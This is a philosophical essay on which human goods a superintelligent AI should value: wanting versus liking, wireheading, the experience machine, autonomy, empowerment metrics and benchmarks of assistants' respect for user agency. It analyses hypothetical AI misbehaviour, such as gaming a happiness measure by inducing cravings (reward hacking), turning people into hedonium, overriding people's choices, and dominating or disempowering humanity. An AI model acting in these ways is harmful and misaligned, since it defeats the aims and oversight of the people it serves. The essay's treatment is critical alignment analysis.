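By the 1980s, neuroscientists knew that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, was important for reward, and most thought it produced pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge recall that they believed this too. But this belief fitted badly with their idea that drugs make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine caused pleasure, addicts should get the same enjoyment from a smaller dose, and nobody thinks addiction works like that.

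Berridge changed his mind after experiments that measured pleasure by facial expressions. Sweet and bitter tastes produce different movements of the face and mouth, many of which rats share with monkeys and human babies, according to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*. The experimenter puts the taste straight into the animal's mouth, so the animal does not have to approach or choose the food. This separates how much an animal likes a taste from how hard it will work to get it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that destroying dopamine fibres with a toxin, or blocking dopamine with drugs, changes how much animals choose to eat but may leave their facial reactions to tastes unchanged. Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more of it, but *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* concludes that changing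 dopamine does not reliably change liking in animals or people.

Berridge therefore distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Liking seems to depend on a few small areas of the brain called hedonic hotspots. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the hotspots' circuit as fragile and the circuit for wanting as robust, and suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

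In one experiment, whenever a rat touched a metal rod, the rod shocked it and a laser activated cells in its central amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* reports that the rats kept returning to touch the rod, and even nibbled it, despite repeated shocks. In a later study, *Wanting what hurts*, rats climbed over a barrier to reach it. The rats eagerly pursued something that hurt them, though the researchers think they may have wanted the rod and not the shocks, which may still have been unpleasant.

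*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, which divides wanting from liking less sharply. In this theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification makes an animal both work for a reward and feel good on getting it. Rolls may well be right about ordinary life, since animals that wanted useless things would waste their energy. But a laser can apparently increase wanting without increasing liking, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same to people.

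If an AI told to make people happy judged their happiness by what they pursued, it could make them crave something and then supply it. They would come back for more every day, and the AI would count this as success even if they no longer enjoyed what it gave them.

### Smiling faces and wireheading

In a 2002 book, Bill Hibbard proposed programming superintelligences to maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how such an AI would determine whether it had succeeded. In his example, which Heylighen retells, the AI notices that happy people smile and adopts the number of smiling faces as its measure. The most efficient way to raise that number is to fill the universe with tiny molecular smiling faces, using people and everything else as material.

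Hibbard and others replied that an AI that confused happiness with smiley faces would not be superintelligent. They are right that a superintelligence would know the difference, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, knowing it would not change a goal of producing smiles. Heylighen, who doubts many of the usual arguments about AI risk, accepts that badly specified goals are a real problem. When an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, researchers call it reward hacking.

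Berridge's experiments also relied on facial expressions, which seem to be a good measure of pleasure in rats because a rat gains nothing by pretending to enjoy sugar. Smiles are good evidence of happiness unless someone has a reason to produce them without it. An AI that scanned brains would have a better measure than one that counted smiles, but it could still make the same mistake if it measured wanting instead of enjoyment, or if it built something that reproduced the brain signal without the feeling.

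Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by direct stimulation instead of by the activities that normally bring it. The essay *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* imagines an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain", and asks whether anyone would care which way it was set. Surely no one would, so satisfying a reward function need not create any joy. A commenter replies that stimulating a rat's brain probably does please the rat, partly because the rat acts as though it wants more. This is weak evidence, because the rats that kept touching the shock rod also acted as though they wanted more.

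Wireheading could therefore go wrong in two ways. If the electrode increased only wanting, the AI would have failed to produce joy, and a hedonist would object as strongly as anyone. If the electrode reached the right hotspots, the AI would have produced the joy it intended. A man might then lie in bed feeling overwhelming, genuine joy for the rest of his life, having lost his friends, his work and everything else he cared about. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* suggests that hedonism today might cover every state that the brain's pleasure areas generate, whatever causes it. If so, a hedonist would have to call this an excellent life.

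### Nozick's experience machine

The life of a man with an electrode in his brain is easy to object to because it looks so empty from outside. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes something much more attractive. The machine stimulates people's brains so that they feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. They choose their experiences in advance and, once inside, believe it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

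Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. They may also want contact with something deeper than a world people have made. He concluded that things other than experience matter to us.

In a later version, from 1989, he asked readers to imagine that their children would have very satisfying lives based on deceptions they never discovered. The children's friends would only pretend to admire their work, and their spouses would be secretly unfaithful. Few parents would want this for a child, even if it felt wonderful. The example has no tanks or electrodes for readers to dislike, and it makes clear that the concern is for the child's own good.

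### How people answer when the question changes

Researchers have put several versions of the machine to students and to people recruited online.

| The choice | Who answered | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's original machine (Weijers (2013)) | 79 students | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Leave it for a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
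| Leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Choose for a stranger who was happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 students | 45% |
| Choose for a stranger who would be equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 people online | 90% |
| Accept a machine that serves one person (Weijers) | 140 people online | 58% |
| The same, when family and friends have all accepted one (Weijers) | 101 people online | 32% |

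The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in sunglasses arrives one Saturday, explains that because of a mistake your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard thought the answers showed that people prefer the life they already have. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still gives this as one explanation for people's reluctance to plug in, along with a dislike of risk. However, his samples were so small that the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student.

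*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, by Dan Weijers, tried to remove this bias. Weijers told students about a stranger who had spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all the stranger's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, and he now had to choose between the two lives permanently. About 55% thought the machine was best for him, whereas only 16% chose the machine in Nozick's original scenario.

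The status quo explains only part of this change. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers divides it into three steps. Acceptance rose by 16 percentage points when irrelevant details were removed from the story, by another 12 when the question was about a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger's past was divided between both lives. Only the last step deals directly with the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the total. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the effect of attachment to one's own present life, but the two steps together still leave 16 points unexplained.

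Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Weijers had also made Boris much happier in the machine. People can think reality is good in itself and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. Suppose that the machine offers *J*ₘ units of joy, real life offers *J*ᵣ, and being real is worth *r* units. Someone who cares about both should choose the machine when

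*J*ₘ − *J*ᵣ > *r*

Prison makes *J*ᵣ very low, so it is no surprise that most students stayed in the machine. When Rowland told people that Boris would be equally happy in either life, the left side became zero, and 73 of 81 chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Monaco result is harder to explain in this way. A rich artist's life offers plenty of joy and is also real, but half the students still turned it down. They may have preferred what they were used to, or not wanted to lose the people they knew. Weijers's later surveys partly support the second explanation. Acceptance of the machine rose from 42% to 68% when participants learned that their family and friends had all gone into their own machines. Much of what people value about reality therefore seems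 to be the other people in it. But a hedonist could also explain the rise, because staying outside had become lonelier.

### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists can say that people refuse Nozick's machine for reasons unrelated to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused it in Weijers's study ignored some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told them to set these aside. Philosophers were about as likely as other people to make such mistakes.

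Rowland's result needs a different answer, because the two lives were equally happy. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss the answer that nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. Suppose both lives contain happiness worth *J*, and there is a small chance, *p*, that reality adds further value, *r*. The real life then has an expected value of *J* + *pr* and the machine only *J*, so even someone 99% sure of hedonism would choose reality when it meant giving up no happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rowland should have let people answer that the two lives were equally good.

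These replies show that the machine does not refute hedonism by itself, but they do little to show that hedonism is true. Weijers thinks his improved version gives no strong evidence either way. When Rowland asked people to explain their answers, most of those who chose reality said that it mattered in itself, and only one said that the choice made no difference. People would also refuse the machine for a stranger who will not remember choosing, and a hedonist cannot explain that refusal by saying that the idea of the machine distresses them.

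The evidence therefore supports the more modest view that joy is good in itself and very important, but probably isn't the only such good. An AI should be especially careful here because it could put everyone into experience machines permanently. If hedonism is true, people who stay outside miss some joy, but if it is false, people inside lose something that monitoring from within the machine would not reveal.

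### Whether joy needs variety, challenge and company

Nozick also imagined a machine in which everyone shares the same illusion, which he thought would be less objectionable but still bad. Yudkowsky is less concerned with whether a world is real than with what people do there. In essays on what he calls fun theory, from 2008 and 2009, he argued that a good future needs new things to learn, problems that are hard to solve, and other people whose lives affect ours. In one example, an AI shares nearly all human values but does not mind repetition, so it finds the single best experience and replays it for ever. Each replay could be full of joy, but Yudkowsky thinks such a future would lack almost everything worth having.

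A hedonist would object that variety, challenge and company are valuable only as causes of joy. On this view, people need new music because they tire of the old, value difficulty because success feels better after it, and want friends because they enjoy their company. If an AI could make the thousandth hearing of a song as delightful as the first, the hedonist would see no reason to write another.

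Nozick imagines one woman whose happiness rises steadily from 2 to 8 over sixty years, and another whose happiness falls from 8 to 2. Both average 5, for a total of 300, and the figures already include any pleasure from hope or pain from regret. Most people would prefer the rising life, and Nozick thinks many would accept a slightly lower total to have it. If so, the shape of a life matters as well as the amount of joy in it. A hedonist could answer that we cannot really imagine the falling life without adding extra disappointment. That may be true, but it is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

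The evidence about company is mixed. In one of the experiments in *Wanting without enjoying*, 45 people chose between watching short videos alone and sharing them with a partner. They chose to share on 69.5% of trials, and gave up an average of 0.7 cents each time to do so. Greater enjoyment does not seem to explain their choice, which counts against the idea that people want company only for the joy it brings. But rats also wanted the rod that shocked them, so wanting something without enjoying it doesn't prove that it is good. Unlike the rats, people can think about their wish for company and still endorse it, as nearly everyone does.

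Yudkowsky's claim seems too strong if it means that joy is worthless without these things. The woman's forgotten hour in the sun involved no challenge or company, but it was still good for her. He is more convincing about whole lives and futures, since few people would choose to repeat the same perfect hour forever, even if they knew they would never get bored.

### An AI that valued only comfort, or only joy

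An AI that valued only comfort would keep people warm, fed and safe, and would treat their worries with drugs or changes to their brains. It would discourage love affairs, difficult work and competitive sport, because these upset people. It would have a reason to keep people alive, since only living people can be comfortable. Like freedom from disease, comfort has a natural limit, so an AI that cared only about the people now alive could largely achieve it with modest resources.

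Joy has no such obvious limit. An AI that maximised it would try to give each person as much joy as a brain could feel, and then alter brains so they could feel more. It would accept fear or exhaustion that led to greater joy, but direct stimulation would probably take fewer resources. If it wanted as much joy as possible in total, it would soon judge human bodies a poor use of matter and might convert them into hedonium, a hypothetical material arranged to produce the most pleasure from the fewest resources.

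An AI that valued only comfort would keep a mountaineer at home, where she would be warm and would no longer miss the mountains. An AI that valued only joy would give her the feeling of reaching the summit, over and over, without the climb. If she said she wanted to climb the real mountain herself, neither AI would have any reason to let her unless refusing made her less comfortable or less happy, and both could change her brain to prevent that.

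## Self-determination

An AI that valued self-determination would let the mountaineer climb the real mountain, because she had decided to. It would also have a reason not to use her as raw material, because killing her would end her ability to make decisions. Self-determination means running one's own life by making the important choices and having them take effect. Philosophers and psychologists often call it autonomy. Overriding someone's choice for her own good is paternalism, and the AIs that valued only health, comfort or joy would all do it.

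### Kant on ends and means

Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat a rational being merely as a means, but always also as an end. A climber who hires a guide uses him to reach the summit, but not merely as a means, because the guide has agreed to the job. A man who borrows money on a promise he means to break does use the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to what is really happening. Burning people for fuel would plainly violate Kant's principle.

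Kant held that rational beings have dignity because they set goals for themselves, meaning that nothing can be exchanged for them. Other things have a price, because their value depends on someone wanting them or being able to use them. Helping someone therefore means helping them with their own goals. Kant wrote that he could not benefit anyone, except young children and the insane, by following his own idea of happiness instead of theirs. He also thought that a government that treated its subjects as a father treats his children would be the worst despotism imaginable.

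This argument does not assume that people choose well, so it is not weakened if an AI would choose better. Kant thought that each of us necessarily regards her own existence as an end, and that the same ground holds for everyone else. The second step is the argument's weak point. Many philosophers doubt it, because the fact that my goals matter to me does not obviously show that yours must matter to me too.

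### Mill, and an adviser who knows better

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that interference in a person's own affairs tends to be misguided, because she usually knows her feelings and circumstances far better than others do and cares more about the result. He also thought that people exercise their judgement and moral sense only by choosing, and that these weaken without use, as muscles do. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn and say prayers, and thought that replacing men and women with them would be a considerable loss.

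The argument from knowledge fails if an AI judges a person's interests better than she does, because it rests on Mill's claim that she is the best judge of them. Suppose a woman choosing between two job offers would pick the one that suited her in 70% of such cases, and the AI would pick it in 95%. If the AI advises her, and she takes its advice four times in five and otherwise relies on her own judgement, she will be right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of cases. Deciding for her would then gain only five percentage points, compared with 25 if she had no advice. Superior knowledge is mostly a reason to advise people, and it becomes a reason to overrule them only when they have heard the advice and rejected it.

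The argument from development holds up better, since the AI's intelligence gives her no practice in choosing. However, a mistake that kills her teaches her nothing, and an AI could train her judgement on choices without consequences, as pilots train in simulators. If choosing were valuable only as practice, simulated choices would be enough. Mill seems to have valued it for more than that, since he wrote that a person's own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not best in itself. The AI's greater knowledge does not weaken that claim, though the claim is hard to reconcile with Mill's stated view that only happiness is desirable as an end.

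### Being at someone's mercy

Republican philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) think that a person can lose her freedom even if nobody ever interferes with her. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, retells an example from Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of this view, in which a rider lets a bridled horse go wherever it pleases. Pettit denies that the horse is free, because it goes where it likes only as long as the rider allows.

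Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person subject to it has no reliable control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. A ruler who interferes only for people's good still dominates them if they cannot stop him. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without needing to grovel.

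People have obvious reasons to dislike being at someone's mercy, since his mood may change and in the meantime they have to watch it and flatter him. Republican theorists make the stronger claim that something is wrong even if he will certainly never interfere. John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see and is locked in. When he wakes up, he is delighted with the company and never tries to leave. This is close to an isolation test for freedom, since being able to leave would change nothing about his evening. Some people will say he has lost nothing. Others would be angry to learn about the lock even after a perfect evening, and it is hard to dismiss their anger as a mistake about the facts.

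### Autonomy as a psychological need

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed self-determination theory, hold that everyone needs autonomy, along with competence and close relationships, whatever their culture. By autonomy they mean acting willingly and endorsing what one does, which is different from independence. A monk can be autonomous in this sense while obeying his abbot, if he does so gladly, and living alone does not make a man autonomous if he resents it.

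Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested the theory in *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures*. They gave questionnaires to 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, whose average age was 20. Participants rated, for example, whether they felt a sense of choice and freedom in what they did, and whether most of it felt like something they had to do. Satisfaction of each of the three needs predicted well-being separately from the other two, and frustration of each predicted ill-being. The links were equally strong in all four countries and no weaker among people who wanted autonomy less, as one would expect if autonomy is a need rather than a taste.

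The study correlates questionnaire answers, so it cannot rule out that cheerful people simply feel freer. The main criticism of the theory, though, is that it describes a Western ideal rather than human nature. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Iyengar and Lepper gave word puzzles to American children. Those of European descent did best when they chose the puzzles themselves, while those of Asian descent did best when they believed their mothers had chosen them. Defenders answer that the children of Asian descent were still autonomous because they willingly accepted their mothers' choice.

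That answer saves the theory, but it makes autonomy a much weaker protection against an AI, because someone who gladly let an AI arrange her whole life would count as autonomous too. An AI could also make people feel that they are choosing when they are not, much as it could make them smile without making them happy. The research is good evidence that people in many cultures do better when they feel that their lives are their own, but it does little to show whether that feeling has to be true.

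### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is a measure of what people can actually bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, describe it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states of its environment. The full definition takes the maximum:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), over all the ways she might choose her action

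Here *A* is what she does and *S*′ is the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information, *I*, is the number of bits we would learn about the later state by finding out what she did. Because we take the maximum, this measures what she could do, regardless of what she actually does.

If she can reliably reach any of eight outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she can reach only two, it is 1 bit. Now suppose that an AI keeps her in perfect health and comfort but always overrides her choices and brings about whatever it thinks best. Her action then tells us nothing about what will happen, and her empowerment is 0. If something reverses her choice with probability *q*, a choice between two outcomes is worth

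1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

| Her situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Eight outcomes reliably within reach | 3 bits |
| Two outcomes reliably within reach | 1 bit |
| Two outcomes, but her choice is reversed one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Two outcomes, but a coin toss decides between them | 0 bits |
| The AI always overrides her | 0 bits |
| Two outcomes, and the AI always does the opposite of what she chooses | 1 bit |

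The last row is correct because her action still determines the result. She could get whatever she wanted by asking for the opposite, but only if she knew that her requests were being reversed.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should preserve and increase people's empowerment. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, developed a way for an AI to assist someone by keeping her options open in this way. The AI does not need to guess what she wants, which is the usual method and can go badly if the guess is wrong. Because empowerment takes too long to calculate in realistic settings, Du and colleagues used a quicker approximation, and demonstrated it with people steering a simulated spacecraft.

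Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, apply the idea to humanity as a whole. Their measure covers a wide variety of possible human goals and allows for the mistakes people make. It also penalises inequality, so it ranks two people having 3 bits each above one having 6 and the other none, even though the totals are equal. Their AI would maximise this measure only "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. They cautiously claim that this approach might be safer than giving an AI a direct description of what is good.

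An AI that protected people's empowerment would certainly not turn them into raw material, since that would reduce it to zero. But the basic measure misses much of what people want from self-determination:

- It ignores what the options are worth. A choice of eight soups counts for as much as a choice of eight careers.
- It ignores manipulation. If an AI secretly shaped a woman's desires so that she always picked the option it preferred, she would still have 3 bits, because she *could* have picked the others.
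- It ignores domination. Pettit's horse has as much empowerment as a wild one, as long as the rider leaves the reins alone.
- It counts commitments as losses. Marrying, having children and making promises all close off options, so an AI that maximised empowerment might discourage them.

Heitzig and Potham's version should do better on the first point than on manipulation. Weakness on manipulation seems the most serious fault in a measure meant for a superintelligence.

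### Refusing life-saving treatment

In 2002 an English court heard the case of Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down and wanted her doctors to switch off her ventilator. The doctors thought this was wrong and hoped she would try rehabilitation. The judge found that she was competent to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Another hospital then did as she asked, and she died.

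An AI that valued only health would have kept Ms B on the ventilator. An AI that maximised empowerment would have done the same, because even with few options she had more alive than dead. It would have protected her future choices by blocking the one she cared about most. Only an AI that treated her self-determination as a limit on what it may do to her, instead of a quantity to increase, would have let her refuse it.

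Such an AI could still check that the refusal was really hers. Under English law, a competent person has to be able to understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Mill would allow a brief intervention. He thought anyone could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he may cross. A patient who has misunderstood her prognosis, or whose depression might lift within weeks, is in some ways like the man who has not been warned. Waiting a few weeks would harm her much less than a mistaken death, but the same reasoning cannot justify keeping her on a ventilator for years.

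Mill also denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, because that would use their freedom to give up freedom for good. If anything, his reason supports the patient's refusal of treatment, even though one could say that she too is using her freedom to give it up for good. A slave spends the rest of his life under someone else's will, and so would she if doctors ventilated her by force.

A superintelligence might be able to cure the paralysis, and then most patients in Ms B's position would presumably want to live. It might also be able to talk almost anyone out of almost any decision. If it can predict exactly which sentences will change her mind, persuading her starts to resemble overriding her. It should probably tell her what is true and relevant, answer her questions, and stop there. Sometimes a patient will die whom a more forceful AI would have saved, and anyone who thinks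 health matters more than self-determination will find that unacceptable.

### Whether a friendly master would be so bad

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the republican view to superintelligence. As Luck presents the argument, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our lives whenever it liked. A government can respect its citizens' freedom because they can ultimately overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow concludes that we should not want even a friendly one to exist.

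Luck replies that the same argument applies to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere as he pleased, nobody could remove him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would like such a God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. (This will not move everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God.)

Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They succeed if their AI cannot act against their interests, but an AI that can do so stops them. The second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as people can have while the AI can still interfere when that is right.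 Interference also has a downside, so it would not be right to prevent every small wrong. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes a similar point, that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always a bad thing.

Luck's example is persuasive, but it shows less than he needs. His AI stops people from killing others, which Mill would also allow, but this does not justify a power to overrule Ms B about her own ventilator. Luck accepts whatever paternalism is warranted, but he does not say how much that is. He also compares the AI to parents, whose power over their children seems justified even though it limits their children's freedom. He admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, whereas people would never outgrow a superintelligence.

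The other difficulty is knowing whether the master is good. Luck defends domination only by the right kind of agent, and says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that his approach is highly problematic if we understand how such an AI works, and even more so if we do not. In Luck's comparison, God is perfectly good by definition, but people could judge an AI only by its record so far and could do nothing if they had misjudged it.

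In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), Bales distinguishes three losses people might suffer that are usually grouped together as "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life from day to day. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Bales is not answering Luck, and he mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad. He also assumes an AI that has no concern for human flourishing.

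| What the AI does | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could overrule people but never does | Yes, unless its power is legitimate | No | No |
| Keeps people healthy and overrules all their choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves people most of Earth and takes the rest of the galaxy | Depends on what it could do to them | No | Largely |

Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but they have agreed to it and benefit from it, so it would be odd to say that he disempowers them. This suggests a middle position between Luck and Sparrow, in which people might legitimately give an AI power over them. But the players can leave the team. If nobody could withdraw consent from a superintelligence, its power would be much harder to justify, even if everyone had agreed at the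 start.

Bales also points out that an AI can gain power without taking any from people. For example, someone who finds a cure for cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. As in the raw-material argument, the danger is greatest if more resources would always serve the AI's goals. Bales thinks the arguments for expecting such an AI are speculative, and that it remains an open question whether AI will radically disempower people.

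*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on an internet forum, predicts an outcome similar to the last row of the table, in which AIs that cared slightly about humanity would give people an excellent life on a tiny share of the universe's resources. The essay argues that this need not involve coercion. Physics governs everything people do without making their decisions any less their own, and a superintelligence could in principle shape the world in a similarly unobtrusive way. But a superintelligence, unlike physics, might prefer some human decisions to others, and it could arrange people's surroundings so that they nearly always chose what it wanted. The essay is more convincing about what people would lose. Even if they were free to develop as they liked, they could never become as capable as the AIs, which would have kept nearly all the resources.

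Most people would accept a friendly master if the alternative were extinction. Sparrow's complaint still has merit, because people would depend entirely on the AI's continuing goodwill. How much this should worry them depends on how stable that goodwill is and whether they can find out.

### How current assistants treat people's choices

Today's AI systems mostly advise people, so researchers can test whether that advice supports or undermines people's control over their own lives. Sturgeon and colleagues define human agency as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. They tested 25 models, the newest from 2025, on six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, an AI wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI scored the models' replies.

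| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulating values | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim among many facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
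| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The palindrome test is the closest parallel here to the mountaineer's case, because it shows whether an AI will help with a goal it might consider foolish. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on this test, at 25.1%. They scored highest, at 59.5%, on leaving major decisions to the user. xAI's models did the reverse, with 52.0% on the palindrome test and 17.8% on decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues think that models trained to follow instructions may do well when respecting someone means agreeing with her, but badly when it means pushing back.

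The six behaviours may not all support agency. A woman who asks an AI to choose between two jobs has chosen to ask, and refusing to answer her could itself be paternalistic. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their criteria are contestable and advise developers not to treat the scores as a target. When 468 people rated some of the same replies, they often disagreed, and the AI judge agreed more closely with their average rating than individual people did.

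*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of ten models available in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It used conversations of up to six exchanges instead of single messages. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%. For example, when one simulated user was deciding between two jobs, the assistant opened with a recommendation. The models also supported independent reasoning less often with teenagers than with adults. The simulated users were designed to be pushy, and reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in about 71% of the conversations they sampled, so the results may exaggerate how often assistants behave like this in ordinary use.

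Neither test followed real people to see whether they became less able to manage without an AI. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes to measure this over time by looking for signs such as users making fewer attempts to do things alone, or repeatedly handing over decisions they could reasonably make themselves. Even good results would only show how an assistant behaves while people can still ignore it or switch it off, whereas a superintelligence would have to respect choices it could easily override.

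### An AI that valued only self-determination

An AI that valued only self-determination would let people smoke, climb mountains and refuse treatment. It would relieve pain when someone asked. It would have much less reason to look after those who make no real choices, such as newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, unless it gave weight to their past or future choices. Most animals would get no protection. It would also need a rule beyond "respect everyone's choices" for cases in which one person's choice defeats another's.

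If the AI's goal was to maximize the number of choices made, it would have a reason to build new minds that could make more choices with less matter, and people would again be a poor use of resources. People would be safer if its goal was never to override anyone, but their safety would depend largely on what it counted as overriding. If it counted only force and threats, it could enclose the Sun, leave people in the dark, and still respect their decisions. To protect people, it would also have to count taking away the conditions their plans depend on.

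## Which of the five are valued for their own sake

An AI that valued self-determination would have to protect whatever people's plans depend on, including warmth, light and a working body, but only as means, and an agent drops a means when it finds a better one. It therefore matters which of the five goods an AI should value for their own sake and which it could safely treat as ways of getting the others.

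### Three theories of well-being

Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows Parfit in dividing theories of what is good for someone in itself into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. An AI aligned with people's well-being would need one of these, or a mixture, to decide what it should want for people as an end.

Hedonists keep only two of the five goods, freedom from suffering and joy, and count the other three as means.

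Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Many count only what she wants for its own sake, since otherwise someone who wanted money only to buy a house would benefit twice, once from the money and again from the house. Whether each of the five goods is valuable in itself then depends on whether she wants it for its own sake. This explains why the mountaineer should climb the real mountain instead of only having the feeling of climbing it, because the real climb is what she wants. But Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and makes people wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which they can always get. Taking it would satisfy many desires, yet hardly anyone would think it made their life better. A desire theorist can reply that what counts is the kind of life a person wants overall, and few people want to live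 like that. The reply works for Parfit's drug, but an AI that could create the morning craving could presumably also change what kind of life a person wants.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for everyone, whether or not people like or care about them, as Oxford's Uehiro Centre explains. Such a list can include all five goods. Its weakness is that theorists must explain why these things belong on it, and "they just seem good" explains little. It could also imply that a man's life is going well when he has everything on the list and cares about none of it. Parfit suggested a compromise in which enjoying things that are worth enjoying is good for people. On that view, neither the joy nor its object may be worth much alone.

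| Good | Best argument that it is terminal | Best argument that it is instrumental | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Some athletes enjoy a body that works well, whatever it wins them | A healthy body that will never wake does its owner no good | Instrumental | Terminal for some people | On many lists |
| Information in a mind | People want to keep their own memories, even sad ones | A file that nobody will ever run does nobody any good | Instrumental | Terminal for some people | Rarely listed, though knowledge and friendship depend on it |
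| Freedom from suffering | An hour of agony is bad even if the victim forgets it | Relief lets people get on with other things, and some would rather keep their grief | Terminal | Terminal for nearly everyone | On most lists |
| Comfort and joy | A happy hour is good even if nothing comes of it | Joy is a sign that other things are going well, and few would want it without them | Terminal | Terminal for nearly everyone | On nearly all lists |
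| Self-determination | People object to a locked door even if they never try it | People who choose for themselves usually get what suits them | Instrumental | Terminal for many people | On many lists |

The entries under desire theories are guesses about what people want, and a survey could in principle correct them. The other two theories do not depend on what people want, so their supporters have to rely on imagined cases.

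### How far to trust the isolation test

Most of those imagined cases are isolation tests, like the ones about the working kidney and the unread file. G. E. Moore made the method famous in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he asked which things would be good even if they existed entirely alone.

The best-known weakness of the test is that people may still imagine the effects they are supposed to ignore. The woman with the harmless dysfunction, for example, may want a cure only because she still pictures the dysfunction getting worse. Asking her more firmly to ignore the effects may not help, because people often can't tell that they are still thinking of them.

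We can detect this error by testing something that everyone agrees is only a means. Money that could never buy anything or relieve its owner's worries would be worthless to him. If people still say they want more of it, they are probably thinking of what money usually buys.

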